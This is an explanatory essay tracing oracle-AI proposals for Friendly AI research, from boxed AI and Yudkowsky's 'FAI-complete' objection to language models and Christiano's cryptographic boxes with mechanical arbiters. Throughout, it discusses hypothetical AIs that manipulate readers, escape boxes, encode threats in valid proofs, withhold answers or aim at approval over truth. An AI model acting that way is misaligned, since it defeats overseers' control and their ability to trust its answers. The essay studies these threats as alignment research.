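# Using Oracle AI for Friendliness Research: From Boxed AI to Language Models

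## What an oracle was meant to contribute to Friendly AI

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. Since the early 2000s, people worried about where AI is heading have suggested building one and asking it how to make other AI safe. They reason that if machines are going to become more intelligent than their builders, and their builders do not know how to give them good goals, then such a machine might help with the problem, provided it only answered questions.

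The safe AI that the askers had in mind was a *Friendly AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as the AI improves itself. *Friendliness research* is research on how to build one. Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000.

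### The problem between 2001 and 2005

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, thought AI might pass the human level and keep improving, very quickly by human standards, because an AI can rewrite its own code and add hardware, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. He concluded that a safeguard that depends on the AI being dim or misinformed may work for a while but will fail in the long run. He also concluded that a cautious planner should assume nobody will be able to restrain the AI by force.

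That leaves the AI's goals. Yudkowsky wrote that if a Friendly AI ever stopped wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". He compared such an AI to Gandhi, who could have become cruel but didn't want to, because people would have suffered. A Friendly AI with full access to its own code would keep its good goals for a similar reason.

Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the work into three problems and ranked them by theoretical difficulty. He considered the easiest to be keeping a well-specified target fixed while the system that holds it rewrites itself. Choosing something good for the AI to do was harder, and the hardest was designing a framework for such a target that does not wipe out the human species by default. For example, if programmers train an AI to make humans smile, it may end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and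 cover the solar system with them. If the goal is instead a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them, the AI may fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers that represent total reward. In both cases the AI works properly, but the programmers specified a stand-in for what they wanted, and a powerful enough system found a way to satisfy only the stand-in.

Yudkowsky proposed an answer to the middle problem, the choice of what the AI should do. He wanted the AI to work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and to act where those wishes converge. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The 2004 essay describes this goal but, as he acknowledged, contains almost nothing about how to implement it.

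He also worried about time. More computing power "helps not at all on FAI", but it lets a careless team build something lethal with less skill, because the team can search blindly for designs that work. An oracle looks attractive because, if brute computing power could produce a machine that answered hard questions well, faster computers would help friendliness research too.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

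*Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate later took place, credits the term to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. It was in use by December 2005, when someone used it on a mailing list without explaining it. Computer scientists already used "oracle" in a narrower sense, for a hypothetical black box that solves a given mathematical problem in one step, even if no computer could solve it. Bostrom's oracle is a system that people would have to build, and it answers questions asked in ordinary language.

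An oracle is usually defined by contrast. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an undated paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom directed, compares it with two other kinds of superintelligent system. A *genie* tries to carry out its owner's wishes. A *sovereign* acts on its own goals. If a hospital wants a cure for some cancer, an oracle prints the formula of a drug, and people decide whether to make it. A genie, told to cure the cancer, starts producing the drug and getting it to patients. A sovereign may cure the cancer without being asked, or may leave it alone, depending on what it values. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI is a sovereign under this scheme. He wrote in 2001 that the finished AI would be independent of its programmers and would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from anyone else.

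*Boxing* an AI means isolating it so that nothing leaves except an approved output. People often confuse boxed AIs with oracles ("AI-in-a-box" is a common synonym for an oracle), but an oracle is defined by its job of answering questions, not by how it is contained. One can box a machine whose goals nobody trusts, and one can also imagine an oracle with hardly any box that is safe because its only aim is to give accurate answers. Yudkowsky, who played a boxed AI in 2002 and persuaded some of his human gatekeepers to release him, had little confidence in boxing.

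The Oxford paper also gives a reason to expect that a safe oracle would be easier to build than a safe sovereign. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to hold their own values, which they would have to spell out in great detail. But they would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately, and this shorter description should be much easier to get right. The argument seems correct, but it covers only writing the specification. A group that knows exactly what it wants from an oracle may still not know how to give a machine that goal and no other. The groups would also disagree again over which questions to ask it.

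### Three things to ask for: a theory, a design, a test

Someone could ask an oracle for at least three quite different kinds of help with Friendly AI, and a bad answer would do different damage in each case.

Researchers could ask an oracle for a theory of friendliness, meaning general knowledge about how goals behave in minds that change themselves. They might ask, "Under what conditions does a system that rewrites its own code keep the goal it started with?" The oracle would reply with an explanation or a proof, which researchers would have to understand before they could use it. Yudkowsky compared Friendliness itself to wanting to fly to London, and the theory to an explanation of a Boeing 747. An oracle that supplied only theory would leave people to build the aircraft. This would be slow, but researchers who had to follow every step would have many chances to notice a wrong one.

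An oracle could also be asked for a finished design. Yudkowsky wrote the sample question in 2004 and meant to put it to an AI himself: "What should the code of a Friendly AI look like?" People could run the code it gave them without understanding it. He thought of extrapolated volition as a starting process, good enough to be asked what should replace it. His plan and the oracle plan both have a machine do some of the design work, but they differ over what has to come first. Yudkowsky held that the AI needs a satisfactory grasp of human wishes before the question is worth asking, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum".

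Fred, a character in the same essay, is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines putting the question about the code to the person Fred would become after years of study, and doubts that today's Fred would even recognise that person. Anyone who asks a superintelligent oracle for a complete Friendly AI is in a similar position, because they may have no way to tell whether the code it returns is right.

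The remaining request is for a test, in which people make the design themselves and use the oracle to look for faults in it. They might ask, "If we switch on the system described in these files, what will the world be like in a hundred years?" Yudkowsky had considered two tests of his own. In 2001 he proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which a version of the AI must still make good decisions with half its mind shut down, with false information, with deliberate bugs in its code and with its safeguards off. In 2004 he discussed a *Last Judge*, an unusually tolerant person who looks at the future the AI is about to bring about and answers only yes or no. He was uneasy about the Judge because, he pointed out, much of what would horrify an American of 1800 about the America of 2000, such as interracial marriage, is moral progress. He still held that nobody should trust any part of such a system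 before seeing that it works better than they do.

Testing a design requires less of the oracle than producing one. A report of a fault is more useful than a report of none, because the designers can check for the fault themselves but would have to trust the oracle that there isn't one. A wrong theory misleads whoever accepts it, and a wrong design does harm when somebody runs it. A wrong "no fault found" is perhaps worse than it looks, because it comes last, when the people in charge are already inclined to go ahead.

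### The SL4 exchange of December 2005

Bostrom and Michael Wilson, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued over the proposal on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and its consequences. Wilson had brought up what he took to be Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005) quoted him at length and replied on 11 December in *Re: Passive AI*.

Wilson had been studying ways to build an oracle, which he thought would be hard but much easier than any of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI proposals. He also thought an oracle "a tremendously dangerous thing to have around", and his reason has lasted. If someone asks an oracle for a plan of action and carries it out, the oracle shapes the world through that person about as freely as a genie would, yet nobody has done any work on getting it to understand what the asker really intends. Wilson was scathing about letting the public, or even experts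 at large, know that such a machine existed, because some fool would soon ask it how to build a *seed AI*, an AI made to improve itself, to serve his own ambitions. But he expected that a secret oracle in the hands of moral and cautious researchers would reduce the overall risk of a Friendly AI project.

Bostrom first said that "preferred option" was too strong and that he had no settled opinion. He then suggested a potential advantage of an oracle, which is that the goal of answering questions under a few simple constraints seems easier to state than the goal of remaking the world according to humanity's extrapolated volition. In his sketch of such a goal, the machine should find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using only certain circuits and certain sources of information, and deliver the answer as a ten-page printout.

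If people could write rules that prevent crude disasters, such as an oracle converting the universe into computing hardware in order to answer better, they could ask the oracle for cancer drugs or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI. They could also test a possible step by asking what would happen if they took it. Bostrom thought it better to consult a superintelligence on such matters first than to launch a world-transforming AI and hope for the best.

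The five-second limit is meant to stop an oracle from seizing resources. It doesn't address Wilson's worry, which was about the content of the ten pages. Bostrom replied that the right to ask questions would have to be limited. A wise asker could ask questions that made later steps safer. An unwise asker might ask dangerous ones, but would presumably have built an unsafe AI directly if there had been no oracle. He added that whoever builds the first general AI, whether the Singularity Institute, the Pentagon or the United Nations, faces the problem of choosing who gets control.

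The argument about the unwise asker works for a group that could have built the dangerous AI without help, but not for Wilson's fool, who gets the knowledge he lacked from the oracle. Bostrom's only answer to the fool is to restrict access to the oracle, which puts him closer to Wilson than Wilson's tone suggests. Both thought an oracle might make things safer if careful people used it, but neither explained how those people would recognise a subtly bad plan.

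Bostrom also touched on the Last Judge. He suggested that askers responsible enough to worry about that role could ask the oracle how to handle it, and that they could use an oracle without ever taking the role on. He did not claim that this removed the need for a theory of friendliness. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he rechecked the oracle idea "every year or so" out of respect for Bostrom, but that its proper name was a "Friendly Oracle AI", since building one skips none of the theoretical work.

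### Friendliness research and alignment research

Few people now speak of friendliness research. The nearest current term is *alignment research*, and two wiki entries show the change. LessWrong's entry describes the oracle as a proposed solution to the problem of developing Friendly AI, while *Oracle AI*, on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, describes it as a proposed solution to "the AI alignment problem".

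Alignment research is broader than Friendliness research. Friendliness research pursued one very demanding goal, a self-improving AI that stays good for humanity as a whole however powerful it becomes. Some alignment researchers share that goal, but the field also includes a great deal of work on existing systems, such as getting a language model to do what its developers intend. An AI that faithfully serves its developers could count as aligned in this sense and still fall well short of Friendly, because Yudkowsky's Friendly AI gives its programmers no special authority. A report that an AI has helped with alignment research therefore does not necessarily mean that it helped with Friendliness.

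The proposal itself has changed form about as often as the vocabulary:

- Early 2000s to about 2010: the boxed AI, which researchers keep isolated and ask for advice or for a design.
- 2012 to 2014: the oracle as a subject of academic study. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling one, and Bostrom returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).
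- 2017 to 2019: the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.
- 2022 to 2023: the language model that predicts what alignment researchers would go on to write.
- 2022 onwards: the automated alignment researcher, an AI system that carries out alignment research tasks largely by itself.

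## Must an oracle that can design a Friendly AI already be Friendly?

Yudkowsky's main objection to the oracle in *Dreams of Friendliness* is that it has to be *FAI-complete* if people can ask it in English, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" He modelled the term on "AI-complete", which researchers use for a task that nobody could automate without building a human-level AI. An FAI-complete task is one that nobody can solve without also solving the Friendly AI problem. If he was right, the oracle proposal is circular, because people wanted the oracle to help them solve that problem.

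The rest of the post contains most of the reasoning. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Answering hard questions well takes powerful optimisation, meaning a search that reliably finds the few good answers among an enormous number of bad ones.
2. An oracle that correctly answers the question about the code must grasp what people mean by "right".
3. To build a machine that optimises powerfully, grasps "right" and still only answers questions in the way its builders meant them, one has to solve the Friendly AI problem.
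4. So whoever has such an oracle has already solved Friendly AI.

Anyone can type the question into a chatbot today, so the argument has to be about oracles that answer it correctly.

A shorter argument for the conclusion fails. Computer scientists show that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing that a solution to the first would yield a solution to the second. An oracle that could write the code of a Friendly AI would give people a Friendly AI, so building the oracle is at least as hard in this sense. But that is why the oracle was attractive, and it doesn't show that the builders need the solution beforehand. People can write chess programs without knowing the best moves. The proposal is circular only if some part of building the oracle requires solving Friendly AI first, and whether it does depends on the numbered premises.

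### Does answering questions take powerful optimisation?

Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought an oracle wouldn't need goals. He suspected they thought so because answering a question doesn't feel like wanting anything. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" notices no goal, but has used a watch bought for the purpose and a brain shaped by long evolution. A superintelligent oracle would have to choose how to attack a problem, work out what information it lacked and improve its own code. Yudkowsky didn't mind if people quibbled over the word "goal", so long as they admitted that an oracle needed this kind of optimisation. He worried about its side effects. Natural selection, for example, optimised humans only for replicating themselves, but they went on to alter much of the Earth's land.

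In the comments, Shane Legg, who worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, objected that a safe oracle could be much more passive than this. He imagined a program that takes in data, updates one huge probability distribution, and halts. People could then consult the distribution, for example to see how likely one event is given another. Legg compared the program to gzip, a common file compression program, running on an absurdly large computer. Compression is closely related to prediction because a program that can predict the next part of a file needs less space to store it. He thought the danger lay in what people would do with such a machine, which might include modifying it to collect its own data.

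Yudkowsky asked what the distribution would have to contain. If someone asks what a typical unFriendly AI would do, the machine may have to run a model of one to answer accurately, and then only a sandbox built by humans separates that model from the world. He also imagined Legg's program searching through arbitrary programs for the best predictor of its data. The selected program might contain a self-improving AI, or it might have used the internet connection to take over unguarded computers. Legg conceded that running arbitrary code could be a problem, but he had in mind something simpler, more like *context tree weighting*, a method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence by averaging over many simple models of the symbols just before it.

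Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws. Legg guessed that it couldn't, though with other statistical methods its predictions might approximate their effect. He suggested using it on financial markets, where the investor Jim Simons had made $3 billion the previous year through a company that looked for statistical patterns. But nobody can ask a market forecaster for the code of a Friendly AI, and Legg accepted that his machine might fall short of what Yudkowsky meant by an oracle. The first premise therefore still holds for any oracle powerful enough to be asked for a design.

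The exchange also showed that optimisation comes in degrees, and nobody in the thread knew at what degree it becomes dangerous. A commenter named Vladimir guessed that the trouble starts when a system models its own hardware and the outside world as parts of the same computation, because using the outside world then becomes another way of computing. Legg found this plausible and thought the line between the two kinds of system might be very thin. A later commenter didn't believe the story about the search, and expected that a theorem prover looking for compression algorithms with provably good efficiency would never create an AI that takes over the internet. That seems right as long as the prover only proves things about the algorithms without running them.

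### Knowing what is right and caring about it

The second premise requires the oracle to grasp "right". In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why examples alone might not teach a machine such a category. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A category sorts every possible image into members and non-members, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining categories, so a learner with no initial preference among them would have to see every possible image before only one category remained. Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some categories from the start, a tendency called *inductive bias*. A machine with a different bias from ours may agree with us on every example we show it and disagree on the next case.

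Legg doubted that morality would be hard for a machine to learn. Yudkowsky had described a category that no sensible mind would bother with, consisting of sentences whose letters, converted to numbers and added up, give a total with two square factors. Legg agreed that a superintelligence would ignore that category, but argued that morals are everywhere in human life. Soap opera characters face ethical decisions, politicians talk about their values, and friends call to talk about break-ups. A machine surrounded by people would need to understand their morals to explain what they do, whether it meant to help them or eliminate them.

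If Legg was right, the second premise adds almost no work for the builders, because a superintelligence that has observed enough people will know what they call right. It might know this the way a con man knows what his victims value. A Friendly AI also has to care about what people value, that is, choose its actions accordingly, and Legg's argument gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would. He also limited the argument to current human morality. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition depends on how that morality would develop, and Legg had only a hunch that a superintelligence would work this out too.

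The conclusion of the FAI-complete argument follows only if the oracle must care about what people value, since only then would its builders have solved Friendly AI. But to write the code of a Friendly AI when asked, an oracle needs only to know what people value and to aim to tell them the truth. An oracle that cared only about the accuracy of its answers could in principle do this, so it does not have to be Friendly itself. Yudkowsky asked why anyone with an oracle that understood "should" would not "just unleash the should function". The function would be a piece of knowledge inside one machine, and someone would still have to work out how to build another machine that acts on it.

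The third premise is stronger than it looks. Even the indifferent oracle needs the goal of answering questions, and Yudkowsky considered giving a machine that goal "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". The goal would be something like "do nothing to the outside world, except by answering questions from the programmers, the way they meant them". Each part of it relies on a category that is obvious to people but may not be to a machine.

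He illustrated this with the first part. Suppose the programmers assign a utility of −∞ to any effect on the world other than an answer, where utility is the score by which the AI ranks outcomes. The gravity of the AI's spinning hard drive moves objects outside the room by about the width of a neutron, and chaotic physics can amplify that movement into a hurricane somewhere. If an action has any probability *p* above zero of causing a forbidden effect, its expected utility is *p* × (−∞) plus a finite amount, which is still −∞. Every possible action gets the same score, so the AI has no basis for choosing one.

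Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly proposal, though he had heard people make it. A more careful designer would forbid only large effects, or would reward accuracy within a time limit, as Bostrom's five-second sketch did. But it is hard to define a large effect without referring to what people care about. The oracle would also have to keep only answering questions through perhaps a billion rewrites of its own code, and that stability is as hard to achieve in an oracle as in a Friendly AI.

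So the builders would need much of a theory of friendliness before they started, though probably not all of it. They could leave out the choice of what an AI should do with the world, which Yudkowsky had ranked in 2004 as harder than keeping a target fixed. This mattered to people who doubted that the full theory would arrive in time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the Oxford paper, lists "friendly utility functions" among approaches that were still underdeveloped, just before its discussion of the oracle.

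### Theories and tests

Yudkowsky's sentence is about a finished design. If researchers ask only for theory, such as the conditions under which a system that rewrites itself keeps its original goal, their question doesn't involve the concept of "right". An oracle with no idea of human values could answer it as it would answer a question in number theory. The second premise then no longer applies, which leaves only the difficulty of building something powerful that answers honestly.

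Only some tests require the oracle to have a grasp of values. It can find an invalid step in a proof without one, but it needs one to answer a question like "What will the world be like in a hundred years if we switch this on?" Any answer short enough to read leaves out nearly everything that will happen, so the oracle has to pick out what the askers would want to know. Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would warn people "if anything of value is lost". It could do so without valuing those things itself, if it knew what they were and aimed to report their loss.

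A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Peter complained that Yudkowsky hadn't considered the best possible version of an oracle. Peter asked whether Bostrom's oracle would use English or a language as precise as computer code, and whether Bostrom would restrict the questions. He could imagine systems ranging from an ordinary software verification tool to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky was attacking. Yudkowsky replied only about the superintelligent end of this range. He still thought the best possible version was a Friendly oracle, which could check the distant effects of its answers and refuse to give them. He then asked how much safer this would be than a Friendly AI that acts freely.

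Another commenter had suggested that it might add two bits of safety to the fifty that came from the theory. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, two more bits reduce that chance to a quarter of what it was. This hardly matters if the theory has already reduced the risk to about one in a quadrillion, as fifty bits would, but it matters a great deal if a mistake in the theory means the real risk is one in ten.

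One commenter saw only one reason to build a Friendly oracle, which was to have it immediately review the plans for a full Friendly AI, correct them and explain any features its builders hadn't noticed. A bug that would be catastrophic in the full AI might be survivable in the oracle, which could then point it out. This is probably the best use that anyone in the thread proposed, but it works only for bugs that don't prevent the oracle from detecting them. If the builders gave both machines the same mistaken account of "right", the oracle would check the plans against that account and find nothing wrong.

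Another critic thought the scheme was unstable. To be useful, an oracle has to get closer to Friendliness than its builders can, but if it gets all the way there, it is already a Friendly AI. The critic found it odd to design a machine that can identify the right goals but doesn't adopt them, and asked why an oracle that knows how to keep an AI's goals stable wouldn't fix itself. The difference between knowing and caring answers most of this objection. A historian may understand a religion better than most believers do without converting. Similarly, an oracle would rewrite itself into a Friendly AI only if it already cared about being one.

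### What language models' grasp of values shows

In 2008 both sides were arguing about hypothetical machines. Developers have since built large language models by training them to predict text and then adjusting them with human feedback. These models answer moral questions competently, although nobody specified human values for them by hand. People disagree about how relevant this is to the old arguments.

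Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI should probably consider alignment easier than they used to. He agreed that they had never expected an AI to be unable to understand human values. But he recalled them emphasizing a different problem, *value identification*, which is to produce an explicit function that judges how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands values may be useless for this, because it might lie or stay silent. People could ask GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, which outcomes were good and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's, and it generally did what they meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that a near-future model could serve as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about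 human values, and he regarded the problem of making an AI care about them as unsolved.

Barnett had some evidence for his account of what MIRI used to believe. In Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a building, and a genie can grant this in ways that leave her badly hurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this fictional depiction of AI "pretty realistic". He told his audience that most of the critical work was in learning the right objective and making sure the AI was properly hooked up to it. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both parts to be hard.

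Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought since 1996 that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences, and he had stressed the complexity of wishes because a complicated target is harder to get into those preferences than a simple one. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of holding the belief Yudkowsky denied. Soares made a protest similar to Yudkowsky's, then said he could only half see Barnett's point.

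In a summary that Barnett accepted, one commenter argued that if human values take a great deal of information to write down, nobody will get them into an AI by luck. But once a good language model contains those values, a programmer can refer to them in a single line, by having the program query the model about what's good. Someone replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what's good, and nobody thinks that solves part of alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers can consult a model millions of times while training another system, which they can't do with a stranger on the phone. But it does show that a short reference to human values is no use until a machine acts on it.

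Soares also doubted that GPT-4 had the right values to point to. He thought it was easy to work out what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but hard to single out concepts that remain good when a superintelligence optimises for them as hard as it can. He thought people can't do this directly either, though sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the machine at a process of reflection. Small errors in a model of how people reflect could lead that process to very different conclusions. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "human values" means. Barnett meant roughly what one learns by asking people, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would conclude after a great deal of idealised thought.

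Barnett asked Soares to name something people could do that models still couldn't do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data from before 1991, then asking it what superintelligent machines should do, to see if it came up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He didn't expect the next models to manage it. He considered this only a tangential test of whether a model can identify values, but it would be quite a good test of whether a model can do friendliness research, because it requires a new idea about the problem rather than a judgment about a particular case.

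Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched humans in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's quip that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that were true, any machine that could understand the question about the code would already be dangerous. In an essay that Barnett quotes, Bensinger had made the related argument that programmers can't simply tell a young AI to become Friendly once it is clever enough to understand the theory, because they have to write the instruction in code before the machine can understand what they mean by it. Language models reverse this order. They can interpret what people mean fairly well long before they are superintelligent, so researchers can ask them questions about values while they are still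 unable to overpower us.

Barnett returned to the post a year later, admitted wording it carelessly, and offered a narrower claim. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its logical extreme, and current language models usually don't treat instructions that way. This describes the models' behaviour but doesn't settle what they care about. One participant in the 2023 discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. Another thought that the models did care about people's preferences, and that the main question was whether a much more powerful AI would do so robustly, with no other aims alongside and under far heavier optimisation. This participant would have changed their mind somewhat if developers had made models impossible to jailbreak without relying on extra filters.

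The second premise now gives the FAI-complete argument much less support, because developers can get a machine with roughly an ordinary person's grasp of "right" without first solving Friendly AI. The argument has to rest instead on the difficulty of making the machine answer truthfully. Soares recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI that people train by approving or disapproving of its outputs might end up aiming at what people value, or at whatever they approve. The two aims differ only when something looks good to people but isn't. An oracle with the second aim could understand "right" perfectly well and still answer a request for a Friendly AI's code with the code that the asker was most likely to approve.

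## Asking a boxed AI for a design that can be verified

An oracle might answer with whatever people are likely to approve, so its users could accept only answers that pass a mechanical check. Paul Christiano proposed this in two LessWrong posts in December 2010. At the time he called himself a cryptographer, not an AI researcher, but he later became one of the best-known people in alignment research.

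Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) concerns a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal is clever enough to design a Friendly AI, but it is probably indifferent to people and likely to destroy everything if someone simply tells it to make one. Christiano proposed running Hal in encrypted form, so that it could think but couldn't affect anything outside its own computation. The rest of the scheme goes like this:

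1. Hal gets whatever information about the world it wants and a few hours to run, and then submits the code of a single AI.
2. The operators destroy Hal.
3. A simple program called the arbiter tests whether the code belongs to a class of AIs that researchers know to be Friendly. The operators learn only whether it passed.
4. If it passed, they run the new AI and read what it has to say. If it failed, they do nothing.

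Hal might manipulate a human reader but not a very simple program, so Christiano wanted the arbiter to be simple enough that people could prove in advance what it would do with any input. He thought any weak point in the scheme would be in the friendliness test rather than the box.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

A logical formula with 100 variables, each either true or false, has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible assignments of values. A computer that tried a billion assignments a second could need 40 trillion years to find one that makes the formula true, or to establish that none does. Checking an assignment that someone supplies takes only moments, because the computer just has to put in the 100 values and work out the result. Clever search methods are often much faster than trying every assignment, but nobody knows one that is fast for every formula.

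Mathematical proofs are similar. Finding one may take mathematicians centuries, but each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it without any insight into the subject. One commenter objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes every such checker hackable. The theorem says, roughly, that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Others replied that he had confused checking a proof with finding one. The theorem limits programs that search for proofs, whereas a checker only has to decide whether a given proof is valid. Ordinary bugs are a more reasonable worry, though another participant estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines, and a proof checker can be much shorter than that.

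In Christiano's scheme, Hal would find a design and the arbiter would check it. Christiano pointed out that the arbiter wouldn't have to judge every possible program. It could recognise only programs of some very special form and reject all others. Anyone who hopes to prove even one AI Friendly needs at least the ability to recognise such programs.

The arbiter can also reject good designs, since the operators lose little by trying again, but it must not pass a bad one. If a test wrongly passed one design in a trillion, someone submitting designs at random would probably never submit that one, but a hostile superintelligence would search for it.

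### The missing formula

The 100-variable problem comes with a formula to check solutions against, but nobody has a formula for friendliness. One of Christiano's commenters imagined that researchers might someday write a system of equations whose every solution encodes the source code of a Friendly AI. They could then check a proposed solution by plugging it in, even if they couldn't solve the equations themselves. The commenter acknowledged that writing the equations would be the hard part. If the equations amounted to counting smiles, for example, an AI that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces would pass the check.

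In 2012 a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion of criticisms by the co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared proving an AI design Friendly with cryptography. Cryptographers have had decades to refine their proofs and their definitions of security. The commenter thought that proving Friendliness looked harder and more error-prone, probably by a large margin, and that there wouldn't be decades to get it right. Someone else in the discussion described two ways a formal definition of safety could be wrong, neither of which a proof checker would detect. The definition might fail to express the values its programmers had in mind, or it might express them perfectly when the values themselves lead to a catastrophe that nobody anticipated.

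Yudkowsky had a different objection. Christiano's scheme is useful only if three things are true at the same time:

- people can prove that a mind is Friendly even though a hostile superintelligence designed it;
- people can build a hostile superintelligence;
- people can't build a Friendly AI directly.

Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people could build a boxed superintelligence and verify its design for a Friendly AI, yet be unable to design one themselves. A commenter agreed, arguing that people would need to understand intelligence well to build the superintelligence and friendliness very well to check its design. With both, they should be able to build a Friendly AI themselves. The commenter compared this to space suits for horses, which nobody ever made because by the time people could reach the moon, they could also make electric rovers.

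Another participant rejected the comparison. Electric vehicles were always likely to come before moon landings, but Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that people might work out how to build an AI long before they worked out how to make it Friendly. On his own account, the second and third conditions could easily both hold. The disagreement is about whether people who could check a design could also produce one. With logical formulas, they often can't. With friendliness, if nearly all the difficulty lies in writing the formula, people who have the formula have almost finished, and Hal isn't much use to them. But if finding a program that satisfies the formula is also very hard, Hal could save them an enormous amount of work.

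Someone argued to Yudkowsky that a proof of friendliness must be easier to verify than to produce. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky himself, was "B is false", where B was that premise. When people asked why, the answer was that he had tried to write a paragraph or two and given up because there was too much to explain.

Yudkowsky wanted proofs for an AI that starts out fairly stupid, in the hands of people one can more or less trust, and then rewrites itself a billion times. The AI would prove certain things before each rewrite so that its original goals survived. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he had specified that the guarantee would cover the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, not the consequences of those actions in the world. Such a proof shows that the new version chooses by the same criterion as the old one, but not that the criterion is good. The proofs would preserve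 the good intentions that he assumed the programmers had, but they couldn't create good intentions in a design that came from Hal. He expected that proving a finished design Friendly would take considerably stronger techniques.

One participant still saw a use for Yudkowsky's kind of proof. Hal could submit a program and the steps that lead to it from a program people already know to be Friendly, and the arbiter could check that each step preserves friendliness. This seems right, but it requires a Friendly program to start from. It would give a stronger Friendly AI to people who already had a weak one, which is valuable, though it isn't what they wanted from Hal.

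Christiano answered that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. Hal could invent the techniques for proving friendliness, so people would need only a formal language for defining it. He admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem. He also thought it very unlikely that anyone would build a Friendly AI directly before someone built a hostile one, and said that if he and Yudkowsky were both right, "then we are in trouble".

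His reply addresses the part of the objection about proof techniques. It doesn't supply the formula, and neither man claimed to know how to write one.

### A valid answer chosen to do harm

The first post gives Hal no reason to cooperate. A commenter compared Hal to an inventor locked in a dungeon by a dictator and ordered to build a superweapon, who stalls for as long as he can. Others pointed out that Hal can't stall this way because nobody sees its progress, but it could choose to submit nothing. One of them thought this might well be its best move, since its makers might try again with a similar AI and more computing power, and that AI would be more likely to serve Hal's goals than any Friendly AI would.

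Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (20 December 2010) adds an incentive. The AI, which Christiano called a genie though it only answers questions, hates people but cares even more about its own fate. Its owner can either release it into another world, from which it can't reach ours, or destroy it. A real version might be an AI that wants above all for someone to press its reward button before its punishment button.

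Suppose the owner asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, and promises to destroy the AI unless a checker accepts the proof. The checker ensures that the proof is valid, but a theorem can have many valid proofs, and the AI chooses which one to submit. It could pick one that also encodes a threat, and so trick the reader into giving it more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts how galaxies move might also be a destructive AI. The problem is at least as bad for a Friendly AI's design. If the test leaves out anything that matters, the AI can search all the designs that pass and submit the one that is worst in that respect.

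Christiano tried to take this choice away. In his scheme the owner never sees the AI's message. A filter checks it and reports only "yes" or "no", always after exactly ten minutes so that the AI can't signal by its timing. The owner puts each question to a new AI, releases it if the filter reports "yes", and destroys it otherwise.

The owner asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the filter reports "yes". Suppose this happens at four bits, an unrealistically short length that keeps the example simple. The owner then asks the next AI for a four-bit proof that begins with 0. If it fails, the proof must begin with 1, so the owner asks for one that begins with 10. If the filter reports "yes", the owner asks for one that begins with 100, and if that gets a "no", for one that begins with 1010. If the filter reports "yes" again, the owner knows the whole proof is 1010 without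 having read any text an AI wrote. It is the shortest proof the AIs could find and, among those of that length, the first alphabetically.

No AI can fake a "yes", because the filter requires a proof. An AI can lie only by withholding a proof it has found, and if it does, the owner destroys it.

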